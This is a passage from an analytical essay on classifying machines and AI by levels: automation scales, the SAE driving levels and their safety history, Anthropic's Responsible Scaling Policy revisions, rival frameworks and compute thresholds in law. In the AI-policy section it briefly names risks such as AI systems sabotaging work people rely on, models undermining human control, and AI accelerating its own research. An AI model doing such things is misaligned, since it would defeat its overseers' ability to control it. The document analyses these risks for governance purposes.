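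Researchers outside the company also disagreed, although they could all see Astra's scores, which ranged from almost perfect in mathematics to less than half on office work. In Musser's article, Agüera y Arcas dates AGI to the first language models, because they could attempt an open-ended range of tasks. Joscha Bach, another early advocate of AGI, thinks a truly intelligent system would need far less training text and computing power. Goertzel finds that Astra works faster than he does but lacks a creative spark. Better measurements might settle whether Goertzel is right about creativity, but they wouldn't settle whether breadth, efficiency or creativity matters most.

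A public test at least gives people something definite to argue about. The psychologist Gary Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage had proposed ten very different tasks and said that success on eight would be strong evidence of generality. Their selection is as open to dispute as any other, but if Huang had relied on it, his critics could have counted the tasks Astra had completed, and his supporters could have said which ones they thought were unfair.

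### Stated and concealed choices

Every measure embeds values, so a definition is not flawed merely because it contains a value judgement. A doctor who judges a treatment by how long patients live has put length of life ahead of comfort, and may have good reasons for doing so. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues agree. They describe such assumptions as choices about which people can legitimately disagree, and ask researchers to state them.

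A choice is mostly harmless if readers can see it and nothing important would change under a reasonable alternative. Setting a level at the 90th percentile of skilled adults is arbitrary, but anyone who prefers the 95th can recalculate the results. The harm also depends on what the levels are used for. Leaving out physical tasks does no harm in a comparison of two chatbots, but it could do a lot of harm if a labour ministry used the same grid to predict how many nurses a country will need.

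Concealed choices are worse because the people they affect can't argue with them. When an American adviser called a country traditional, its people couldn't dispute the criteria, because there was hardly any criterion except not being modern. Workers and investors who heard in September 2026 that AGI had arrived were in a similar position. The clearest case is OpenAI's profit trigger. The company's charter gave the public one definition of AGI, but its contract reportedly tied the term to a sum of money, which the public learned about from press reports at the end of 2024.

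Stating a choice isn't always enough, though. Morgan named the invention that marked each of his stages, and any reader could see that he had put his own society at the top. That openness helped later anthropologists criticize him, but it did little for the peoples he had classed as savages and barbarians, who had no say in the ranking.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues find a modern version of this problem in the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Developed countries supplied 89% of the government reviews of the panel's summary for policymakers. Even if the panel disclosed how it counts emissions, a reader who doesn't know carbon accounting couldn't work out what difference another method would have made. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues therefore want the people whom AI will affect to help define its goals, perhaps through citizens' assemblies, in which a small group of ordinary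 people studies and debates an issue. They accept that specialists are indispensable and don't want a referendum on every technical point. But they don't show that an assembly would write a better definition of AGI. An assembly might do better with a narrower task, such as deciding which abilities would be useful or dangerous enough to measure, while specialists design the tests.

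## Forty years of automation levels in engineering and driving

Engineers have sorted machines by degree of automation since 1978, so they have a longer record than AI researchers of how people use such scales once they are published. The best-known engineering scale, the six levels of driving automation, was also the model for levels of AGI. Readers often treated these scales as routes to follow, which their authors hadn't intended.

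### Ten levels for a single decision

Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied how people could operate underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms from a distance. They thought nobody yet knew how to build a fully autonomous robot for this work, so they described ways for a person and a computer to share it. Sheridan and two other researchers later condensed the original three-page table into a list, which Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011), in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, reproduce:

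1. The computer gives no help.
2. It offers a full set of options.
3. It narrows the options to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. It allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. It acts, then informs the person.
8. It acts, and informs the person only if asked.
9. It acts, and its program determines whether to inform the person.
10. It decides everything and ignores the person.

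The title of the original table limited it to "a single elemental decisive step", which covers deciding where to close a gripper but not how to run a whole dive. Later researchers applied the levels to entire machines and missions, and Sheridan remarked that people had taken the descriptions more seriously than he expected.

Even the order of the levels is debatable. A computer at level 3 only draws up a shortlist, but if the person has no other way of learning the options, the shortlist may matter more than the final choice. Johnson and colleagues add that "autonomy" can mean doing a job without help or being free from direction. A machine near the middle of the scale may do the whole job unaided but only on a person's orders. A rank of 6 out of 10 then understates its autonomy in the first sense and overstates it in the second.

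### Why the Pentagon's advisers gave up on levels

By 2012 the American armed forces were using levels of autonomy to plan the development of drones and other unmanned vehicles. The Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), a report by outside advisers to the Secretary of Defense, recommended that they stop using the levels.

The board's main objection was that a machine doesn't have a single level of automation. During one flight, software might keep a drone on its route, a person might interpret the camera images, and the two might revise the plan together. The division of work also changes between take-off, the main part of the mission and landing. A label such as "level 6" can't describe the whole flight, even if it accurately describes one function at one moment.

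According to the Defense Science Board, engineers who treated the levels as a development plan concentrated on the functions a machine needed for the next level and neglected how people would work with it. The resulting systems performed badly when something unexpected happened, and the military services had to assign extra staff to compensate. The board wanted designers to specify who performs each function, at each phase of a mission and each level of command, and what they give up with that arrangement.

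The board thought the military used too little automation, and that talk of levels encouraged commanders to fear machines acting without limits. Its evidence was mostly experts' observations of existing programmes. The board didn't compare projects that used levels with similar ones that didn't, so some of the poor designs may have had other causes, such as the rush to get drones into combat.

### Who watches the road

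SAE International, formerly the Society of Automotive Engineers, first issued J3016, its standard for driving automation, in January 2014. SAE's two-page summary, *Automated Driving*, lists who does what at each level.

| Level | Steering and speed | Who monitors the road | Who takes over in difficulty | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, No automation | driver | driver | driver | not applicable |
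| 1, Driver assistance | system does one, driver the other | driver | driver | some |
| 2, Partial automation | system | driver | driver | some |
| 3, Conditional automation | system | system | driver, when asked | some |
| 4, High automation | system | system | system | some |
| 5, Full automation | system | system | system | all that a human driver could manage |

The important boundary is between levels 2 and 3, where the duty to watch the road passes from the driver to the system.

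The summary states that the levels "imply no particular order of market introduction". It also says that the standard describes "a step-wise progression through the levels", so readers had some reason to see them as a route. A later edition of the standard, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), is much firmer. It calls the levels "nominal, rather than ordinal", meaning that the numbers are only names, and says that they do not rank merit, technical sophistication or order of deployment.

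The denial goes slightly too far. Each level includes everything the system does at the level below and adds something, so the numbers do rank how much of the driving a system takes on. But a higher-level system isn't always harder to build, because the difficulty also depends on where it drives. SAE International points out that driverless airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have worked at level 4 for decades, while a level 3 car that handles mixed traffic in bad weather needs far more advanced technology. Level 4 also covers systems as different as a Waymo taxi in Phoenix and a shuttle on its own track at Heathrow.

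The levels also don't measure performance. The manufacturer assigns a level according to what it designed the system to do, and SAE International says that no practical set of tests could verify the level. The level describes what the driver is supposed to do, which may be very different from what the driver is doing. If a driver falls asleep in a level 3 car, the car is still level 3 and the driver is still responsible for taking over.

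*Talking about automated vehicles* (Hopkins and Schwanen, 2021) describes how discussion of the levels spread from engineers to lawyers, insurers, planners and the public. Many of these people assumed level 5 was the goal, although John Krafcik, then Waymo's chief executive, said in 2018 that he wasn't sure anyone would ever reach it. The levels also draw attention to the car rather than the road. A city might benefit more from a slow shuttle in its own lane than from a more sophisticated car, but the levels don't measure that benefit.

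### The level that Google skipped

Google's self-driving car project, which later became Waymo, originally planned to build a car that shared the driving with a person. Waymo's *Why we’re aiming for fully self-driving vehicles* (2015) describes how the project tested this idea in autumn 2012. Google employees from outside the project drove a Lexus to the freeway, merged, and turned on the self-driving feature for the freeway part of their commute. They had to be ready to take over at any moment, and they signed forms promising to pay attention "100% of the time".

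The volunteers didn't keep the promise. Arab News' *Google ditched autopilot driving feature after test user napped behind wheel* (2017) reports that they napped and put on makeup. In 2017, Waymo showed reporters videos of such tests, filmed in 2013. "It's hard to take over because they have lost contextual awareness," Krafcik said, according to the Gulf Times. The company concluded that it would be unsafe to rely on an alert to make drivers take over, and decided to build only cars that never need them to.

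Strictly speaking, the 2012 trial tested level 2, because the volunteers had to watch the road. Google inferred that level 3 would fail too. The inference is reasonable, since a driver allowed to look away is unlikely to know more about the traffic than one who isn't. But the volunteers were all Google employees, and the published accounts give no figures for how often they looked away or how quickly they could respond.

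Waymo did manage without level 3. It opened its robotaxi service in Nashville to the general public in June 2026 (Walford, 2026, *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*). This is a stronger case of leapfrogging than mobile phones in Africa, because Waymo couldn't buy a finished technology from someone who had already been through the missing stage. However, it skipped level 3 only as a product, since test drivers supervised its prototypes during development.

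Other carmakers are stopping just short of level 3. Huang (2026), in *AI pushes autonomous driving toward a more pragmatic commercial model*, reports that the industry is turning from a race to higher levels towards "Level 2+" systems, which imitate level 3 performance. J3016 doesn't allow this label, because in-between levels make it unclear who is responsible. Selling customers a car that seems to drive itself but still requires constant attention also comes close to repeating Google's 2012 trial.

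### Taking back control

Arkansas Online (2017) reports an experiment at Stanford University in which drivers played a game on a smartphone and then suddenly had to return to driving. Most needed more than five seconds to regain control. At 105 km/h, a car travels about 145 metres in five seconds.

A level 3 system must therefore detect trouble well in advance. This is easier in slow traffic, where a car moving at 30 km/h covers only about 42 metres in five seconds and can usually stop. At motorway speed, a system that can drive safely until its driver is ready may be close to being able to pull over by itself, which would make it level 4.

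At level 2 the driver may get no warning. *Unsafe At Any Level* (Canellas and Haga, 2020) argues that engineers have known since the 1950s that people can't monitor a machine attentively for long. The driver has almost nothing to do for an hour and then suddenly has to take full control. Bainbridge (1983) had noticed the underlying irony in industrial control rooms, where designers who consider people unreliable automate whatever they can and leave those same people the tasks that were too difficult to automate.

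A simple calculation shows how better technology can then cause more crashes. If a system meets *f* situations per million kilometres that it can't handle, and the driver fails to deal with a share *m* of them, the number of crashes is *f* × *m*. These figures are invented:

| Car | Situations the system can't handle (*f*) | Share the driver misses (*m*) | Crashes per million km |
|---|---|---|---|
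| A, basic assistance, attentive driver | 1,000 | 0.1% | 1 |
| B, better system, inattentive driver | 100 | 5% | 5 |
| C, no driver | 0.5 | 100% | 0.5 |

Car B's system fails a tenth as often as car A's, but its driver misses fifty times as large a share of the problems, so it crashes five times as often. Car C is the safest only because its system fails 1/200 as often as car B's. If the makers of car B could keep drivers alert enough to miss only 0.5% of problems, it would be as safe as car C. The middle of the scale is therefore not necessarily dangerous. Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, treated intermediate levels as a possible way to keep operators involved, since a person who still does part of the job has a reason to pay attention.

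Real crashes fit this explanation but don't prove it. Canellas and Haga counted six fatal accidents involving automated vehicles by early 2020, five of them in Teslas operating at level 2. In one, an Apple engineer died in March 2018 when his car hit a highway barrier in California. Tesla replied that the crash could only have happened if he wasn't watching the road, and that the car had warned him several times. We can't tell from six fatal accidents whether level 2 is more dangerous than ordinary driving without knowing how far people drove in each way. Ordinary driving is dangerous too, with about 40,000 deaths on American roads in 2016.

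### Responsibility and risk

The driving levels did give lawmakers a common language. In 2013 the American road safety regulator, NHTSA, had its own scale, whose top level was 4, and a German expert group had another. A law that mentioned "level 4" would have had to specify which scale it meant. Mobility Engineering's *U.S. DoT Chooses SAE J3016 for Vehicle-Autonomy Policy Guidance* reports that the US transport department adopted SAE's definitions in September 2016. Manufacturers would assign the levels, and NHTSA would review them and say if it disagreed. The six levels have kept their basic structure through several revisions of the standard, so laws that refer to them haven't lost their meaning.

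The levels also help settle who had which duty. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide from Newly Possible, reduces the most important point to the rule that if you're expected to pay attention, you're still driving. Some American states have defined "autonomous" vehicles as roughly those at level 3 and above, which puts the legal boundary where the duty to watch the road passes from the driver to the system. Lawmakers could hardly have drawn this line using a general score for how advanced a car is.

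But assigning people a duty doesn't make them able to perform it. Canellas and Haga argue that a court should ask whether a designer could have foreseen the accident, and that decades of research had made accidents like the Apple engineer's foreseeable. The manufacturer also has some influence over who is blamed, because it assigns the level. When it designs and labels a system as level 2, the driver keeps the duty to watch the road, however little the car gives them to do.

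Sheridan himself eventually cited the driving levels as an example of levels that don't suit their context. In *Safe Autonomy*, a proposal on the website of the education group PAVE, the safety engineer Philip Koopman notes that higher levels aren't necessarily safer. He would replace the levels with categories based on how people use the cars. When Canellas and Haga wrote, many states formally regulated automated driving only from level 3 up, although most of the known deaths had occurred at level 2.

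The same problem can arise when a person checks an AI agent's work. Someone who has approved 500 correct invoices may not read the next one carefully, so as an agent becomes more reliable, its reviewer can miss a larger share of its remaining errors. But this pattern depends on a person acting as the backup. If the danger is that someone will use a model to design a pathogen, the risk doesn't depend on a supervisor's attention, and it may well keep rising as the model becomes more capable.

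## Safety levels in AI company policies, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023 to deal with dangers that grow as models become more capable, such as a model helping someone make a pathogen. The policy sorted models into levels and attached stricter safeguards to each one. If the company couldn't have the next level's safeguards ready in time, it would have to stop building or releasing stronger models. Anthropic has since revised the policy eight times, so its versions are a good record of what happens when a company has to act on its own levels.

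### Levels borrowed from the laboratory

Anthropic modelled its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) on the biosafety levels that American laboratories follow for handling microbes. A teaching laboratory that grows harmless bacteria works at level 1, and scientists who study Ebola work at level 4. In the 2023 policy, ASL-1 covered systems that posed no serious risk, such as a chess program, and ASL-2 covered the chatbots of the time. ASL-3 was for models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse or could act on their own to a limited degree. Anthropic did not yet define ASL-4 but promised to do so by the time it built an ASL-3 model.

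Biologists rank microbes and precautions separately. HIV belongs to risk group 3, but laboratories routinely test patients' blood for it at biosafety level 2, because the danger depends partly on what they do with the virus. Anthropic at first used one scale, its AI Safety Levels (ASLs), for both models and precautions. In October 2024 it restricted the ASLs to precautions and wrote separate capability thresholds, which are abilities that oblige the company to act if a model has them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) contains four of these thresholds.

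| Threshold | What a model could do | What Anthropic would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN-3 | significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | apply ASL-3 safeguards against misuse and theft |
| CBRN-4 | substantially help a moderately resourced state programme to develop such weapons | probably apply ASL-4 safeguards, still undefined |
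| AI R&D-4 | fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic | apply ASL-3 security and explain how it had reduced the risks from misaligned goals |
| AI R&D-5 | dramatically accelerate AI progress | apply at least ASL-4 security, which would protect against theft by states |

"Theft" here means theft of a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who has them can run the model without its developer's safeguards.

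If Anthropic couldn't show that a model was well below a threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed it. In May 2025, it therefore activated the ASL-3 safeguards for Claude Opus 4 without being sure that the model had reached the CBRN-3 threshold.

Anthropic described the whole policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards, and many people took this as a promise to pause if necessary. But a footnote contained an exception. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organization GovAI, traces how that exception widened. The first version of the policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version on, Anthropic could loosen them if a rival was about to pass one of the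 thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

Anthropic had begun to move away from a single ranking before anyone debated the pause. In March 2025 it gave up its promise to define each level's tests in advance because, it wrote, capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". A model might be close to automating a junior researcher's job and far from helping a weapons programme, so no single number could describe its capabilities. The numbers in the labels no longer matched either, since the AI R&D-4 capability threshold required ASL-3 security.

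### What version 3.0 removed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced the escalating levels with a table of four dangers: known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, sabotage by AI systems that people rely on heavily, and automated research. For each danger, Anthropic lists what it plans to do whatever its rivals do, and what it thinks the whole industry should do.

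Most of the recommendations in the industry column are for a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a given use. For known weapons, a developer should make a "strong argument" that small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, whether they use its products or steal its weights. The developer may choose its own filters and access controls. Under a fixed list of controls, a company could install the required filter and still comply after users had found a way around it, whereas a safety case would have to address the workaround. But a safety case is harder to judge, and Anthropic concedes that different parties may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment.

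Anthropic kept its ASL-3 safeguards and still uses the term for precautions already in place. It replaced the wording that implied a pause with Risk Reports every three to six months and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals that it says are not "hard commitments".

One reason Anthropic gave was that lists of controls for future models had proved "overly rigid". The 2023 policy, for example, had required stricter safeguards if a model could copy itself and survive without help. A year later the company decided that this ability, at the level it had first considered, didn't require those safeguards, and made it a reason for more testing instead.

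Another reason was that Anthropic often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) describes a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, which also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models had appeared by the time such studies finished. The company had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and rivals to act, but it found that its uncertainty about whether a model had crossed one weakened the case for action.

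The company's main argument was that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose the ability to do safety research at the frontier. Some higher safeguards might also be more than any single company could achieve. The research organization RAND had described a security standard, SL5, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, and judged it "currently not possible".

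According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic argued that the old policy gave it an incentive not to declare that it had reached a level, because a declaration could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. OpenAI's AGI clause had created the opposite incentive by making it profitable to declare AGI.

### GovAI's criticisms and its partial defence

Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first, mainly because they thought Anthropic had become more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. A company that breaks a public promise to pause can expect scrutiny and perhaps regulation, but they doubted that a report admitting high risk while justifying the release would provoke the same reaction. They also worried that other companies would copy the weaker commitments without the new reports.

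Their more pointed criticism is that if no company can realistically be careful alone, as Anthropic argues, then Anthropic should be pressing governments harder for rules that bind everyone. They add that it could have promised more on its own without giving up much, such as a minimum number of safety staff or board approval before it releases models above a certain capability. Anthropic also still sets its own goals, grades its own progress and decides what to redact.

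They came to partly defend Anthropic's decision after comparing its realistic options. It could have kept the promise and paused, which they had always thought unlikely. It could have kept the promise and used the footnote, which would have tempted it to understate how much risk its models added. They preferred that it drop the promise openly and explain why. They also valued the Risk Reports because these cover models that a company uses internally and hasn't released.

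Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, says in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always been able to revise its policy, but that readers could easily get the impression that it had bound itself. That is true, so anyone relying on a voluntary policy has reason to read the footnotes. Williams and Freund think Anthropic failed to correct readers' impression while it lasted.

### Doubling the rate of progress

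Anthropic has had the most trouble with its threshold for automated research. In February 2026 it replaced AI R&D-4 and AI R&D-5 with a single test: whether a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one year. It revised that wording in April and again in July. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) now gives two ways a model can meet the threshold.

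One is substitution, which requires that Anthropic's models be able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The other is acceleration, which requires Anthropic to "observe or expect" progress at twice the rate it would have had without much help from AI, and also at twice the fastest rate it sustained over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

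Doubling the rate of progress is a bigger change than it sounds. In the policy's example, a company triples its computing power in a year and also makes its methods three times as efficient. Its "effective" computing power therefore grows ninefold. A second such year would multiply it by nine again, so doubled progress means growth of 9 × 9, or 81-fold, in one year. Growth of 18-fold would be only about 1.3 times the usual rate, because

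ln 18 / ln 9 ≈ 1.3.

If computing power still only triples, better methods have to supply the remaining factor of 27, which is three years of normal improvement in methods (3 × 3 × 3) in a single year. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much more effective labour this would take. Researchers also need computing power to run experiments. If experiments and labour matter equally, tripling the rate at which methods improve requires nine times as much effective labour (3 × 3). Cotra allows for uncertainty about the speed-up and gets a range of four to nine, then raises her estimate to about ten because ideas become harder to find. The result depends heavily on her simple model. If labour counted for 70% and experiments for 30%, the same tripling would need about 4.8 times the labour.

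The condition about automation has already mattered once. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview scored far above the trend on Anthropic's capability index. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the jump, reports estimates of the speed-up ranging from 1.86 to 4.28 times. But Anthropic called the gains it could identify "confidently attributable to human research, not AI assistance". Outsiders could see the jump in the scores but could not check the company's explanation for it.

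Whether progress has doubled also depends on the units, as with the Epoch Capabilities Index. Suppose an index rises from 100 to 110 in one year and to 130 in the next. The yearly gain has doubled, from 10 points to 20, which exactly meets the threshold. If Anthropic had reported the logarithm of the index, the second gain would be only 1.75 times the first, below the threshold, and if it had reported the square, about 2.3 times, above it. Effective computing power is a better unit because it expresses each improvement as the extra computing power that would have achieved the same result, though researchers can only estimate it roughly.

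Under the July revision, AI would not meet the threshold if it only kept overall progress constant as other sources of progress ran out, even if progress would have been far slower without it. Anthropic excluded this case because the threshold is meant to detect AI research that speeds itself up. It added that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

### A threshold met in advance

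Anthropic announced in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its application to sell shares to the public, that it had met this threshold. The filing is dated 26 October, and two amendments followed within about two weeks. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) compared the three versions with the company's safety documents, including its *Risk Report* (2026) and its system cards, the safety summaries that accompany new models. The *System Cards* for Claude Mythos 5.1 (2026) and Claude Opus 5.5 (2026) came out three weeks apart.

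| Date in 2026 | Document | Anthropic's position |
|---|---|---|
| 14 August | public Risk Report | AI research is accelerating, but by less than a factor of 2 |
| 1 September | Mythos 5.1 system card | acceleration is in line with current trends |
| 22 September | Opus 5.5 system card | no sustained doubling that AI accounts for |
| 26 October | original filing | the company may notice an acceleration only afterwards |
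| 2 November | first amendment | it has missed one before, and "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 9 November | Mythos 5.2 system card | this model has not met it, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
| 10 November | second amendment | the company has met it |

The last two entries are compatible because a system card assesses one model, while acceleration concerns the pace of progress across many. Anthropic said that its determination reflected how fast it was progressing overall and what it expected future models to do, not what it had observed from current ones.

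A good reason to allow this is that test scores show that progress has doubled only after researchers have done the work that doubled it, so a safety rule based on those scores would always come into force late. But a forecast is harder for outsiders to check than an observation, especially when the company doesn't publish it. According to Zinner, the filing doesn't specify which models Anthropic has in mind, how much acceleration it expects, or when.

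In May, METR (2026) had tried to check the observed part by reviewing the first Risk Report. It agreed that the risk from automated research was very low, but found that the report's evidence didn't establish this. Much of that evidence came from a small staff survey, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that the argument left out how much AI could accelerate research before fully automating it. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the second report, notes that the best task-based tests had since saturated, meaning that models scored too high for the results to be informative.

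For the August report, METR read a private version with extra data. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster but "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two and more likely too high than too low, but it considered it plausible that "we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one leading indicator in the private version implied a factor of 1.97. In the policy's example, that would mean 76-fold growth in a year, compared with 81-fold for a factor of 2. METR reasonably suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

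METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that Anthropic had plausibly crossed its threshold by 15 July, though most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking it hadn't. The threshold was an early warning, and METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, so even crossing the threshold wouldn't have meant that disaster was near.

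On the same day, METR published a broader study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the study estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a plausible range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the increase. In the policy's example, that range means growth of 17-fold to 729-fold a year. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing for herself and hadn't seen the redacted material, thought the threshold had already been crossed.

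Readers can't do much to settle the disagreement, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including forecasts for future models, saying it could help other developers go faster. METR was free to publish its overall conclusions and to say what kinds of evidence were missing. It also reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so people might still have disagreed after full publication, though they would have been better informed.

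The determination has had modest consequences so far. The 2025 policy would have required security strong enough to stop theft by states in the event of dramatic acceleration, but version 3.4 makes that standard a recommendation for the industry. Anthropic itself plans to run ambitious security projects, test its models for misalignment, and submit its reports to outside review. It also plans to record all critical AI development and use AI to search the records for threats. The policy still requires delays in some circumstances, for instance if Anthropic is clearly ahead of its rivals and can't make a strong argument that it has contained the risk.

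Some of these duties depend on whether Anthropic has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, which the policy defines as one crossing the research threshold. The company has now crossed the threshold but has not named a model that did. It is unclear which duties follow, and Anthropic told investors that it was still "evaluating the implications".

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI published its first Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework the following May. Both frameworks set separate thresholds for each type of harm, so the companies don't have to rank a model that is good at hacking against one that is good at biology.

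The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model is rated High in one of these if it could make existing routes to severe harm more dangerous, and Critical if it could create unprecedented ones. The framework requires adequate safeguards before OpenAI releases a model with either rating, and during development as well if the model is Critical.

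Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. The third version of its framework, from September 2025, has levels for weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and AI research, and a more exploratory approach to models that might undermine human control. When a model reaches a level, the company reviews a safety case before releasing the model. For the AI research levels, it also reviews one before large-scale internal use.

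Separate thresholds for each risk area have been useful in practice. OpenAI first treated a product as High in biology in July 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent, and first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026. With a single scale, it would have had to either apply cybersecurity safeguards early or delay the biology safeguards.

Each type still has ranked steps, and some of these rankings imply an order in which capabilities will arrive. Anthropic's old CBRN-3 threshold covered models that could help novices, and CBRN-4 covered models that could help state programmes. Numbering them this way implies that a model will help novices first. But a specialized protein-design model might save a state's experts years of work and be useless to someone with no laboratory experience. Anthropic's 2025 policy could handle this case because it allowed a model to go straight to a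 higher set of safeguards. A policy that tested for the higher threshold only after a model had passed the lower one could miss it.

The steps also can't be compared between companies. One of OpenAI's tests for Critical self-improvement is whether AI can deliver a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustain that pace for several months. Anthropic's threshold requires only a doubling of the rate of progress. A company whose progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97 would be just below Anthropic's threshold and far below OpenAI's, although both describe AI that dramatically speeds up its own development. A law that referred to "the highest level" would therefore impose different rules on different companies.

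### Levels, rivals and weak tests

Some of the problems with Anthropic's policy would have remained even if it had never used levels, and the pause is the clearest example. Tom's Hardware reported in June 2026 that Anthropic would slow down or pause only if rival laboratories verifiably did the same. A company that had promised to keep its total risk below a fixed number, without using levels, would have faced the same competitive pressure. OpenAI's framework lets it adjust its requirements if a rival releases a High model without comparable safeguards, and Google DeepMind has said that it may follow its own protocols only if others adopt similar ones. According to Anthropic, competition also explains the redactions.

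The pressure is especially strong for automated research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, points out that Anthropic told investors it would lose to its rivals if it failed to automate AI development. Its business plan therefore requires an ability that its policy lists as a danger. Anthropic can still hold back a particular model, and Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that it chose not to release one that appeared stronger than Mythos, but wasn't slowing development broadly.

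Weak measurement would have caused trouble under any policy. A company that adjusted its safeguards continuously would still need to know how much its models help someone to make a weapon, and the biology tests couldn't measure this. An estimate that might be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 would be a poor basis for setting safeguards on a sliding scale too. A sharp line only makes the uncertainty more conspicuous, because 1.97 and 2.03 fall on different sides of it. Perplexity, which some proposals would limit instead, is easier to calculate, but its relation to danger is even less certain.

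Staging itself caused fewer failures. It led Anthropic to group unrelated abilities under one number, and to promise to define the next level before it knew what the next dangers would be. Stage theorists made similar mistakes when they assumed that the features of a society change together and that they could describe a later stage in advance. Anthropic corrected the grouping in 2024 and 2025. It also loosened some security requirements in those years, for example by no longer expecting ASL-3 security to stop sophisticated insiders, but it gave separate reasons for doing so. The grouping therefore seems to have been unnecessary.

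Companies had an incentive not to declare a level because crossing the line brought demanding duties, each company decided for itself whether it had crossed, and rivals would benefit from its delay. Removing any one of these conditions would have weakened the incentive. Anthropic made crossing less burdensome, and nine months later it declared that it had crossed. That fits its argument, but it is only one case, and a company preparing to sell shares has a separate legal reason not to mislead investors about its risks.

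The levels worked for the next step, ASL-3. Anthropic credits the ASL-3 requirements with pushing it to build better filters against weapons-related requests, and it had those filters running by May 2025. By then it had described ASL-3 in detail, had the resources to implement it, and didn't need its rivals' cooperation. None of these conditions held for ASL-4. Reaching a level on paper also didn't guarantee protection. In August 2026 the company disclosed that its chemical and biological filters had contained a gap for eleven months before it noticed.

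## Compute thresholds in law

Anthropic's experience shows how hard it can be to tell whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. Lawmakers have mostly avoided the problem by using a compute threshold, which is the number of training operations (single additions or multiplications) above which a law treats a model differently. Officials can check how many operations a developer used without testing the model, but the count helps them only if it is related to what the model can do.

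### The triggers

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 set the first compute thresholds in October 2023. It required companies to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and on computing clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations a second. Caputo (2025) notes in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that these thresholds were temporary, to be used until the Commerce Department defined its own. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025.

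The European Union's AI Act set its threshold ten times lower. Under Article 51, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations in total. The developer can contest the presumption, and the European Commission can classify a model below the threshold as systemic if it has "high impact capabilities".

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations. According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, this total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes. Anyone who trains, or starts to train, a model above the threshold is a "frontier developer". A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar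 year.

According to a California State Assembly analysis, the law sets no standard for how large developers should manage catastrophic risks and only requires them to explain whether and how they do so. These are risks of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. Fines can reach $1 million per violation, according to *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act*, a summary by the law firm Steptoe.

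New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 with the same compute and revenue figures. The version that legislators first passed used cost instead of revenue, covering models above 10²⁶ operations that cost more than $100 million to train, and models distilled from them for more than $5 million. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* describes a Michigan bill that has no compute threshold and covers any company that spent $100 million in a year and $5 million on a single model.

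| Law | Operations | Revenue | Main duties |
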